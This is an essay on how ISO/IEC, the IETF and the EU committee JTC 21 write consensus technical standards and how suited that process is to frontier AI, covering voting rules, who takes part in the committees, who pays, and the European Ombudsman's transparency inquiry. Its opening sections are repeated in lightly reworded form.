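# How consensus technical standards are written for immature technologies, and whether the process suits frontier AI

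## What a consensus standard is and how one is written

A technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or activity, for repeated use by many people. Standards specify the width of a railway track, the most lead a food may contain and the records a software supplier has to keep. Committees write most of them, with members from companies, public bodies, universities and interest groups. Publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to follow a standard, but some standards are almost as binding as law because regulators, courts, buyers and insurers use them to judge whether work is acceptable.

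### Standards and consensus

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). To be a standard, a document must have the consensus of its makers, be approved by a recognised body, serve common and repeated use, and aim at the best achievable order in its setting. Roberts and Ziosi use this narrow definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, though some scholars also count rules written by business consortia and open-source communities. The narrow definition excludes guidance that a single government agency issues, however many firms follow it. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction, and NIST itself publishes a good deal of voluntary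 AI guidance.

Guide 2 also defines consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. It is difficult to say what counts as "important", and the current edition of the ISO/IEC procedural rules (*Directives, Part 1*; ISO/IEC, 2026) leaves that to the committee's leadership, which decides case by case which interests are concerned and whether an objector speaks for an important part of them. If the objector does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection. If it fails, it can record the opposition and carry on, and the objector can appeal. A finding of consensus is therefore a judgement by a few identifiable people who have a fair amount of discretion.

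Firms have very different reasons to adopt interface standards and safety standards. An interface standard lets products work together. Roberts and Ziosi use the example of rail gauge, since no train can run the length of a line that joins track of two widths. Firms mostly want interface standards because a compatible product reaches a larger market. A safety standard limits harm to others. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, give the example of a limit on lead in food. The limit protects the person who eats the food, but the producer pays for the testing and may be competing with producers that do not comply. Safety standards therefore tend to need pressure from law, customers or insurers, or firms' concern for their reputation.

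Most of the standards proposed for advanced AI are safety standards in this sense. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for interface standards, because one company's model seldom has to connect to another's. That may be changing as AI agents start to interact with each other's systems. NIST reports work on technical protocols for agents, some of it outside the formal standards bodies.

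### The bodies that write them

A standards development organisation (SDO) is a body with formal procedures for writing standards by consensus. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. The two share a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes AI standards. ISO and IEC each have one member per country. In ISO, that member is a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so governments represent their countries in it, though companies can join its technical work. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, and ETSI handles telecommunications.

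The American system is more scattered. ANSI accredits other organisations, such as the mechanical engineers' society ASME, to write standards and checks that their procedures are open and balanced. According to NIST, federal agencies take part as one group of stakeholders among many. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has individuals vote on some projects and companies on others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data online, has no members.

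In ISO, each country votes through its national body. An engineer at a chip company who wants to change an ISO draft has no vote, and neither does the company. The engineer instead joins the national body's committee on the subject, which decides how the country will vote and what comments it will send. The national body may also appoint the engineer to the international working group that drafts the text, where ISO/IEC require experts to act in a personal capacity. Pouget and colleagues describe a similar duty in Europe, where a code of conduct requires drafters to work for the net benefit of the European community, even against their employers' wishes. In the IETF, the engineer can argue for the change directly, in person or on the mailing list.

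### One document's path through ISO

ISO (2026) announced a single set of procedures for ISO and IEC, in force since 5 October 2026, which replaced a common text and separate supplements. The stages of writing a standard are long established. In an invented example, a national body wants an international standard for the locking catch on folding ladders.

**Proposal.** The national body submits a form with a justification, at least an outline of the text, and the name of a project leader. The committee's participating members, or P-members, then vote. These are the countries that have committed to voting on every ballot and contributing to meetings. They normally have 12 weeks to vote, but the chair can shorten this to eight. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of the approving countries must nominate experts to do the work (four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members).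 A vote against counts only if the country gives a reason.

**Working draft.** The experts meet as a working group and write. This stage has no ballot and lasts until they reach consensus among themselves.

**Committee draft.** The draft goes to the committee's member countries, which have eight weeks to comment, or up to 16 if the chair allows it. The committee must respond to every comment. If the countries still disagree, the committee circulates further drafts until the chair finds consensus or the committee abandons or defers the project. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide. The chair can also skip this stage if the experts already agree and the text is well developed.

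**Enquiry ballot.** Every national body in the organisation can now vote, including those that have never sat on the ladder committee. They have 12 weeks to vote yes, vote no or abstain. A yes vote cannot depend on later changes, and a no vote must include technical comments. *Opplæringstrinn II*, Standard Norge's course notes for Norwegian committee members, describes the whole sequence as agreement that widens from the experts to the committee and then to the countries. It advises a national body to abstain if its country has no interest in the subject, no expertise or no agreement at home.

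**Comment resolution.** The working group reviews the comments and revises the text as it sees fit. If the draft passed the vote and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. If it passed but the group has made technical changes, it goes to a final ballot or a second, eight-week enquiry. If it failed, the chair can send a revised text back to an earlier stage or offer it as a lesser kind of document, or the committee can cancel the project.

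In the **final ballot**, national bodies have six weeks to vote, and the thresholds are the same as before. Nobody can make technical changes at this point, so any comments are kept for the next review. Standard Norge expects a country that voted yes at enquiry to vote yes again, unless the text has changed substantially.

**Publication and review.** ISO publishes the standard within six weeks. The committee also sets a stability date, until which users can expect no change. For a first edition, that date is at most five years away. Before then, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. It can confirm a standard any number of times, for up to 12 years each time. It can also start a revision early. From May 2027, stability dates replace ISO's older systematic review.

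On the default periods, voting and commenting alone take 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final ballot. Even if a project shortens or skips every period it can, they take 20 weeks. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot stage within 36 months, though this limit can be extended once by up to 12 months.

Committees have lighter options for subjects that have not settled. A committee can hold an idea as a preliminary work item for 24 months without target dates. It can publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing, after an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds vote of the P-members. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent market needs, requires only a simple majority, but it lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both kinds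 of specification can contain requirements, but they rest on narrower agreement than a full standard because they don't have to pass the enquiry ballot of all countries.

### How a minority can block

The enquiry and final ballots each apply two tests, and a draft must pass both:

- at least two-thirds of the votes that P-members cast are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

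Abstentions drop out of the count, and so do votes against that lack technical comments. Suppose the ladder draft gets these votes at enquiry (the numbers are invented):

| | Yes | No | Abstain | Votes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-members | 21 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| Other national bodies | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 28 | 12 | 2 | 40 |

Among the P-members, 21 of 28 votes (75%) are in favour, so the draft passes the first test. Across all the countries, 12 of 40 votes (30%) are against, so it fails the second and is not approved, even though 70% of the voting countries supported it. Five of the 12 national bodies that voted against it had taken no active part in the committee.

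The draft would have passed if three of those five outside countries had abstained, or had voted no without giving technical reasons, because the count would then have been nine against out of 37, or 24%. An opponent therefore gains a lot by persuading a few undecided countries to vote no and give technical reasons, and a supporter gains nearly as much by persuading them to abstain.

The two-thirds test protects a different group, the P-members that worked on the draft. It prevents outside countries from outvoting a large minority of them. If ten of the 28 P-members object and 20 outside countries all vote yes, ten of 48 votes are against, about 21%, which satisfies the one-quarter test. But only 18 of the 28 P-members, or 64%, support the draft, so it fails.

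A minority that blocks a ballot sends the draft back, usually for negotiation over the passages it dislikes, but cannot impose the text it wants. Pouget and colleagues describe working groups in the similar European procedure that resolve such disputes by leaving out the controversial material. I expect the threat of a no vote to matter more often than the vote itself, because a chair who foresees enough no votes to block the draft will address the objections before the ballot opens.

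## What a consensus standard is and how one is written

A technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or activity, for repeated use by many people. Standards specify such things as the width of a railway track, the maximum lead content of a food and the records a software supplier must keep. Committees write most of them, with members from companies, public bodies, universities and interest groups. Publication alone does not make a standard mandatory, but some standards are almost as binding as law in practice, because regulators, courts, buyers and insurers use them to judge whether work is acceptable.

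### Standards and consensus

The usual definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A document is a standard only if its makers reached consensus on it and a recognised body approved it. It must also serve common and repeated use, and aim at the best achievable order in its setting. Roberts and Ziosi use this narrow definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, though some scholars also count rules written by business consortia and open-source communities. The narrow definition excludes guidance issued by a single government agency, however many firms follow it. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction, and NIST itself publishes a good deal of voluntary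 AI guidance.

Guide 2 also defines consensus as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The current procedural rules, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), leave the committee's leadership to decide case by case which interests are concerned and whether an objector speaks for an important part of them. If the objector does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection. If that fails, it can record the opposition and carry on, and the objector can appeal. A finding of consensus is therefore a judgement by a few identifiable people with a fair amount of discretion.

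Firms' reasons for adopting a standard depend on what it is for. An interface standard lets products work together. Roberts and Ziosi use the example of rail gauge. If a line joins track of two widths, no train can run its full length. Firms mostly want such standards, since a compatible product reaches a larger market. A safety standard limits harm to others. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) gives the example of a limit on lead in food, which protects consumers, while the producer pays for the testing and may have to compete with producers that don't comply. Firms therefore tend to need pressure from law, customers or insurers, or concern for their reputation, to adopt safety standards.

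Most standards work on advanced AI concerns safety in this sense. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for interface standards, because one company's model rarely has to connect to another's. That demand may be growing as AI agents start to interact with other systems. NIST reports work on technical protocols for agents, some of it outside the formal standards bodies.

### The bodies that write them

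A standards development organisation (SDO) is a body with formal procedures for writing standards by consensus. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. They have a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes AI standards. ISO and IEC each have one member per country. In ISO that member is a national standards body, such as BSI for Britain, DIN for Germany or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so governments represent their countries in it, though companies can join its technical work. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are the counterparts of ISO and IEC, and ETSI handles telecommunications.

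The American system is more decentralised. ANSI accredits other organisations, such as ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, to write standards, and checks that their procedures are open and balanced. According to NIST, federal agencies take part as one group of stakeholders among many. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has individuals vote on some projects and companies on others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes protocols that computers use to exchange data online, has no members.

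Votes in ISO belong to countries, so neither an engineer at a chip company nor the company itself can vote on a draft. To change the draft, the engineer joins the national standards body's committee on the subject, which decides how the country will vote and what comments it will send. The national body may also appoint the engineer to the international working group that drafts the text, where ISO/IEC require experts to act in a personal capacity. Pouget and colleagues describe a similar duty in Europe, where a code of conduct binds drafters to work for the net benefit of the European community, even against their employers' preferences. In the IETF, the engineer can argue for the change directly, in person or on the mailing list.

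### One document's path through ISO

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have used a single set of procedures for this path instead of a common text and separate supplements (ISO, 2026). The main stages have changed little. In a hypothetical case, a national body wants an international standard for the locking catch on folding ladders.

The process starts when a national body submits a proposal form with a justification, at least an outline of the text, and the name of a project leader. The committee's participating members, or P-members, then vote. These are the countries that have agreed to vote on every ballot and contribute to meetings. They normally have 12 weeks to vote, which the chair can cut to eight. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of the approving countries must nominate experts to work on the standard (four, if the committee has 16 P-members or fewer).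 Votes against the proposal count only if they include a reason.

The experts then meet as a working group and write a working draft. This stage has no ballot and ends when they reach consensus.

Their text becomes a committee draft and goes to the committee's member countries, which have eight weeks to comment, or up to 16 if the chair allows it. The committee has to respond to every comment. If the countries still disagree, the committee circulates further drafts until the chair finds consensus or the committee abandons or defers the project. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree and the text is well developed.

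At the enquiry ballot, every national body in the organisation can vote, including those that have never sat on the ladder committee. They have 12 weeks to vote yes, vote no or abstain. A national body cannot make a yes vote conditional on later changes, and it must submit technical comments with a no vote. Standard Norge's course notes for Norwegian committee members, *Opplæringstrinn II*, describe the whole sequence as agreement that widens from the experts to the committee and then to the countries.

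The working group goes through the comments and revises the text as it sees fit. If the draft passed the vote and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. If it passed but the group has made technical changes, it goes to a final ballot or to a second enquiry of eight weeks. If it failed, the chair can circulate a revised text again or offer it as a lesser kind of document, or the committee can cancel the project.

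National bodies have six weeks to vote in the final ballot, and the thresholds are the same as at enquiry. Nobody can make technical changes at this stage, so any comments are held for the next review. Standard Norge expects a country that voted yes at enquiry to vote yes again, unless the text has changed substantially. If the vote succeeds, ISO publishes the standard within six weeks.

The committee also gives the standard a stability date, until which users can expect no change. For a first edition, this date is at most five years away. Before the date, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. It can confirm the standard any number of times, for up to 12 years each time, and can still start a revision sooner. From May 2027, stability dates replace ISO's systematic review.

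With the default periods, voting and commenting alone take 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final ballot. Shortening or skipping every period where the rules allow it reduces this to 20 weeks. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot stage within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

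Committees have lighter options than a full standard for subjects that have not settled. A committee can hold an idea as a preliminary work item for 24 months without target dates. It can publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing, after an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds vote of the P-members. For urgent market needs, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification with only a simple majority, but this lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both kinds of specification can contain requirements, but they require less broad agreement than a full standard because they don't have to pass an enquiry ballot of all countries.

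### How a minority can block

The enquiry and final ballots each apply two tests, and a draft must pass both:

- at least two-thirds of the votes that P-members cast are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

Abstentions drop out of the count, and so do votes against that lack technical comments. Suppose the ladder draft gets these votes at enquiry (the numbers are invented):

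| | Yes | No | Abstain | Votes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-members | 21 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| Other national bodies | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 28 | 12 | 2 | 40 |

Among the P-members, 21 of 28 votes are in favour, or 75%, so the draft passes the first test. Across all the voting countries, 12 of 40 votes are against, or 30%, which is enough to defeat the draft. Five of those 12 votes come from national bodies that had no duty to work on it.

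If three of those five outside countries had abstained, or had voted no without giving technical reasons, the draft would have passed with nine votes against out of 37, or 24%. A supporter who cannot win over a doubtful country can therefore still help the draft considerably by persuading that country to abstain.

The two-thirds test protects the P-members, who did the work, by preventing other countries from pushing a text through over the objections of a large minority of them. Suppose ten of the 28 P-members vote against a draft and 20 outside countries all vote for it. Only ten of 48 votes are against, about 21%, which satisfies the one-quarter test. But only 18 of the 28 P-members, or 64%, support the draft, so it fails.

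When a minority blocks a ballot, the draft goes back, usually for negotiation over the passages the objectors dislike. The minority does not automatically get the text it wants. Pouget and colleagues note that working groups in the similar European procedure sometimes settle such disputes by leaving the controversial material out. The threat of a no vote probably matters more often than the vote itself, since a chair who expects a quarter of the votes to go against the draft will try to address the objections before the ballot opens.

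### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF does not decide by counting votes. Its motto comes from a 1992 talk by Dave Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and endorsed "rough consensus and running code". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how rough consensus is supposed to work. A chair may gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against a proposal, but the hum only starts the discussion. Rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered each technical objection.

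Resnick gives the example of a group choosing between protocols X and Y. One participant objects to X because Y is cleaner and easier to code. Others agree that it is, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested design is too risky. If the chair judges that the group has truly weighed the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus for X even though the objector still disagrees. The chair may not do so just because many people called the objection invalid. Resnick even argues that five people for a proposal and a hundred against might still be rough consensus. Trading objections ("drop yours and I'll drop mine") does not produce rough consensus, because it leaves both problems unanswered. This account is partly an ideal, as Resnick wrote the document because IETF practice was drifting towards majority voting.

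*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, describes two levels of maturity. A Proposed Standard is stable and has been widely reviewed, but usually doesn't need running code. To become an Internet Standard, it must spend at least six months at the first level, have at least two independent implementations that work together, and be widely deployed and successfully used. Many specifications never reach the second level. ISO's voting criteria don't require any implementations, so a draft can pass before anyone has built to it.

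The running-code test seems hard to apply to safety. Engineers can quickly check whether two programs exchange data correctly, but it may take years of use to learn whether a safety requirement prevents accidents.

### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard becomes compulsory most directly when a government writes it into a regulation. Roberts and Ziosi describe this practice as widespread, because it lets regulators use the committees' expertise without recreating it. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

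Private parties can also press firms to follow a standard. An auditor certifies that a firm meets the standard, and the firm shows the certificate to its customers. A large buyer can require the certificate in its contracts, so that every supplier that wants its business has to comply. An insurer can refuse to cover firms that don't comply, or charge them more. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that buyers will have the same leverage over AI, because customers for general-purpose models are spread across so many sectors. The 50 standards experts they interviewed reported that uptake of international AI standards is low because there are too few incentives to adopt them.

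In the European Union, some standards fall between mandatory and voluntary. The legislature writes the essential requirements into law in general terms, and the European Commission then asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for standards that supply the technical detail. A standard written at the Commission's request to support EU law is called a harmonised standard. A committee drafts it, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the organisation publishes it. If the Commission finds that the standard matches the law, it cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the product is unlawful.

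The standard remains voluntary. A firm can interpret the law itself and prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the whole argument without the presumption.

The EU's AI Act shows how much a law can leave for a standards committee to decide. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". Pouget and colleagues point out that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, who judges this and how. They doubt it could set a numerical limit, as a food standard can for lead, because AI systems are too varied and too new. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, was given the task of writing the standards and missed its first deadline of April 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 already covers management systems for AI, but the Commission judged its aims and definitions a poor match for the Act's quality-management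 rules and requested a new standard. These requests concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

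## Who takes part in the committees, and who pays

The standards that JTC 21 is writing will largely determine what the AI Act requires of companies in practice, and anyone in a member country can in principle help write them. But taking part costs money and takes a lot of time, and the committee does not publish whom its members work for. The two attempts to count members by employer reached opposite conclusions about whether industry has a majority.

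### How an expert gets a seat

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, as in ISO. The expert or their employer joins the national body, often for a fee, and then its mirror committee, the national group that follows one European or international committee. The expert can then be nominated to one of JTC 21's five working groups, or join the delegation that represents the country at plenary meetings and holds its vote.

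A 2012 EU regulation guarantees four kinds of interest a place in European standards work, and the EU recognises and funds one group for each: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. Officials call them Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that sets the criteria. They can attend and argue but not vote. Other bodies can apply for liaison status. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives the example of AIRISE, a network of 14 European organisations that promotes AI in manufacturing.

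Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the drafters but cannot vote. People outside these groups can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of its choices.

### One company in several delegations

A company can join the national body of every country in which it has a branch. A small firm with offices only in Germany can join DIN, while a multinational with offices in seven countries can join seven national bodies and try to get an employee onto each mirror committee, and from there into each delegation. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described this arrangement in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

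The multinational can make its case in seven countries before their delegations meet, and several of its employees can then support the same point in a working group. This doesn't give it seven votes, since each country's position depends on its whole mirror committee. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give very similar opinions in a meeting, and later learning that they all had the same line manager. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. These recollections show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

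A company with no office in a country may pay a consultant who can join the national body there. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies do this. Their claim is hard to check because participants in JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, and consultants do not have to declare their clients.

A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and industry had a majority in all three that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. In Britain, more than half of the 89 members came from industry, about a fifth were academics and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, industry had 30 of the 52 members, and Philips had more branches on the committee than civil society had organisations. In France, civil society had 4% of the members and researchers had 18%. When a draft comes to a vote, these shares matter more than those in JTC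 21's own working groups, because the mirror committees decide how their countries vote.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require a head of delegation to keep to the agreed national position, so the job carries less power than it may seem to. But it goes to people with time to spare for the committee, and other members tend to listen to them while the national position is still being decided.

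### What a seat costs

For a multinational, the membership fee is a minor expense. Experts usually also pay for their own travel and hotels. In 2025, an expert who wanted to follow both international and European AI standards had to spend five days in Sydney in October, for the plenary of the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42, and four days in Copenhagen in November, for JTC 21. ETUC's newsletter is meant to help civil society follow both committees, but none of its contributors could attend the Sydney meeting in person, so they reported on it from the meeting documents.

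Working time probably costs participants more than travel. In 2025 the draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and the draft on quality management more than 1,100, and the same working group had to deal with both sets. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that consolidating colleagues' feedback while taking part in the meetings was "a full-time job". A large company can employ a standards officer to do this, and may recover the salary if the final text fits the way the company already works. A university lecturer or a small charity has no comparable way to earn the money back.

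Companies also sometimes help pay for meetings. Microsoft provided its Dublin office for a JTC 21 plenary in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) states that the host country's national body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Providing a room seems a weak form of influence compared with assigning a full-time member of staff to standards work.

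The EU pays some of the costs of the groups that lack such backing. The European Commission gives these annual averages:

| Group | Interest represented | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

That is about €4.2 million a year in total, for standards on every subject, not only AI. The EU also funds individual experts through a programme called StandICT.eu, and has offered grants to recruit experts from universities, small firms and civil society.

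According to the European Commission, an evaluation it published in June 2025 found that EU money mostly offsets what participation costs the four groups. This doesn't show that the funding is sufficient, because a group that can afford to follow only two working groups has low costs, and a grant could cover those costs in full while leaving the group unable to join the other three. The evaluation also listed the remaining obstacles: the length of the process and the cost of staying in it, the governance of the standards bodies, and a lack of awareness and skills. The groups also complained that fragmented participation at national level weakens them at European level. A lack of procedural knowledge is another obstacle. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to the documents, on a committee where some members had two decades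 of experience.

The guaranteed place also applies only in Europe. ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the Annex III groups, and Dornier thought that following the international work would require them to double their resources. Much of the text in European standards comes from ISO and IEC. CEN had adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC 81% of its standards from IEC, according to a December 2023 report that Corporate Europe Observatory cites. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

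Even so, the four groups have gained some important positions. SBS convenes the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other non-profits also take part, such as the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality bodies' network Equinet. SaferAI, which works on AI risk, sent people to Copenhagen as members of national delegations.

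Poorer countries have to cover the same fares and hours as richer ones from smaller budgets, and ISO's voting rules add to their disadvantage. A national body that can't afford the duties of a P-member first votes at the enquiry, after the experts have written the text, and its vote counts only towards the one-quarter test. A group of such countries could therefore help to defeat a draft that they had little chance to shape. Richer countries evidently find it hard to take part too. In April 2025 Canada asked SC 42 to make participation easier, and ETUC reports that the subcommittee then surveyed its members on how they recruit and keep people.

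### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21 or whom other participants described as taking part. It found most of them on LinkedIn and a few through conference profiles and similar sources. Of the 143, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, 13 (9%) came from civil society, and 29 fit none of these groups. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

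JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched its own questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The European Commission reported the results in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions: civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, in its response to the campaigners, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority, though it had no official figures then.

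The membership may have changed a little between the two counts, but the different methods seem a likelier explanation. European Commission officials could see a full list of more than 200 registered experts, so the LinkedIn search, which found 143, missed at least 57. That sample is too incomplete to show who had the majority. If the total was exactly 200 and all 143 were categorized correctly, people from outside industry and consulting could have made up anywhere from about 33% of the committee, if all the missing experts came from companies or consultancies, to 61%, if none did.

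Consultants seem more likely than civil servants to mention JTC 21 online, because advertising a seat on the committee may win them clients, while civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory's search may well have found too many consultants as a result, though the organisation saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention the committee. The questionnaire could be skewed in the other direction, because a union representative chaired the task group that ran it, and members who care about representation may have been more willing to answer. The Commission gives no response rate.

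How consultants are classified could explain the whole disagreement. In the LinkedIn sample, 65 of the 143 people came from neither companies nor consultancies. If just seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independents, that group would have had 72 people, a bare majority. The Commission's reply does not define "independents", and a self-employed consultant could honestly choose that label even if their main client were a technology company.

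Both counts also treat all listed members as equal, though most members of a standards committee do very little of the writing. An officer active in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If JTC 21's working groups are similar, a few full-time employees could have far more influence than dozens of registered members who rarely attend. This could also help civil society, whose participants described themselves as very active in the working groups.

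The questionnaire may already have produced better evidence. According to ETUC, it asked about time commitments and experience as well as the interests people represented. A table of hours worked, broken down by type of interest, would show much more about influence than either headcount, and it could leave out names. The committee put the results on its internal platform in August 2025. ETUC promised its readers a synthesis, but its December report listed the survey's topics without the findings.

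### Why the affiliations are not public

One reason is that the online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows members each expert's name, contact details and nominating national body, but not the expert's employer. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations in May 2025, the European Commission said that it therefore had no document to release. Members can presumably often tell who the employer is from a work email address, but outsiders can't see those addresses.

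Confidentiality rules cover much of the rest. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies that cooperate in their work. In January 2025 the European Commission cited data protection and copyright as the reasons for withholding the membership list and minutes from the public. It added that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part, though this would take a lot of effort for someone who only wants to know who is on a committee.

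The code of conduct is narrower than its critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. The fuller wording in the European Commission's reply applies when someone uses information from a meeting and that information is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. This protects people who speak frankly and would not obviously prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of members and their employers. Some participants read the code more broadly, and one told the campaigners that they couldn't even discuss who was on the committee.

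### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to do more to balance the interests represented. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy and new laws.

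European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and put 13 questions to the Commission in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. One concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how. That statement was hard to reconcile with a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which required the Commission to monitor such work in detail. Anjinho also asked to inspect a list of committee members and their employers.

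In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but said the technical content belonged to the standards bodies. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. A company that sells AI systems could not do so, and JTC 21 would lose expertise it badly needs. This is a good argument against excluding companies but a much weaker one against disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer can name Microsoft as an employer and remain on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

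The Commission also argued that the public has no overriding right to see drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect, even though the Court has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards. Anjinho was not fully satisfied. On 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

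The decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, would review the standards meaningfully before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. The public announcement on 27 November was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The title puts the request first, but the complainants lost on the main point, and the suggestions do not oblige the Commission to publish anything.

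### When newcomers slow the work

Open membership makes more work for the people already on a committee, because a group that works by consensus has to listen to whoever joins, and a newcomer may reopen a point settled months earlier. Sometimes the newcomer just doesn't know the history. But sometimes the others agreed easily because nobody with the newcomer's concerns was present, and open membership exists so that such agreements can be reopened.

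Late in 2025, JTC 21's working group on risk management was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft, ETUC reports. ETUC doesn't say who made the requests, so newcomers may have made few of them. AFNOR, the French national body, is preparing training for current and prospective members with EU support, which could at least reduce the repetition that comes from inexperience.

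In October 2025 the board that oversees technical work at CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send the texts to the working groups for final comments. Some experts objected, ETUC reports, and the committee's chair took their concerns into account in planning how to carry out the decision. Groups chosen this way should lose less time on explanations. The selection will also favour people who could already afford to be active, including ANEC and SBS but probably more people from large companies.

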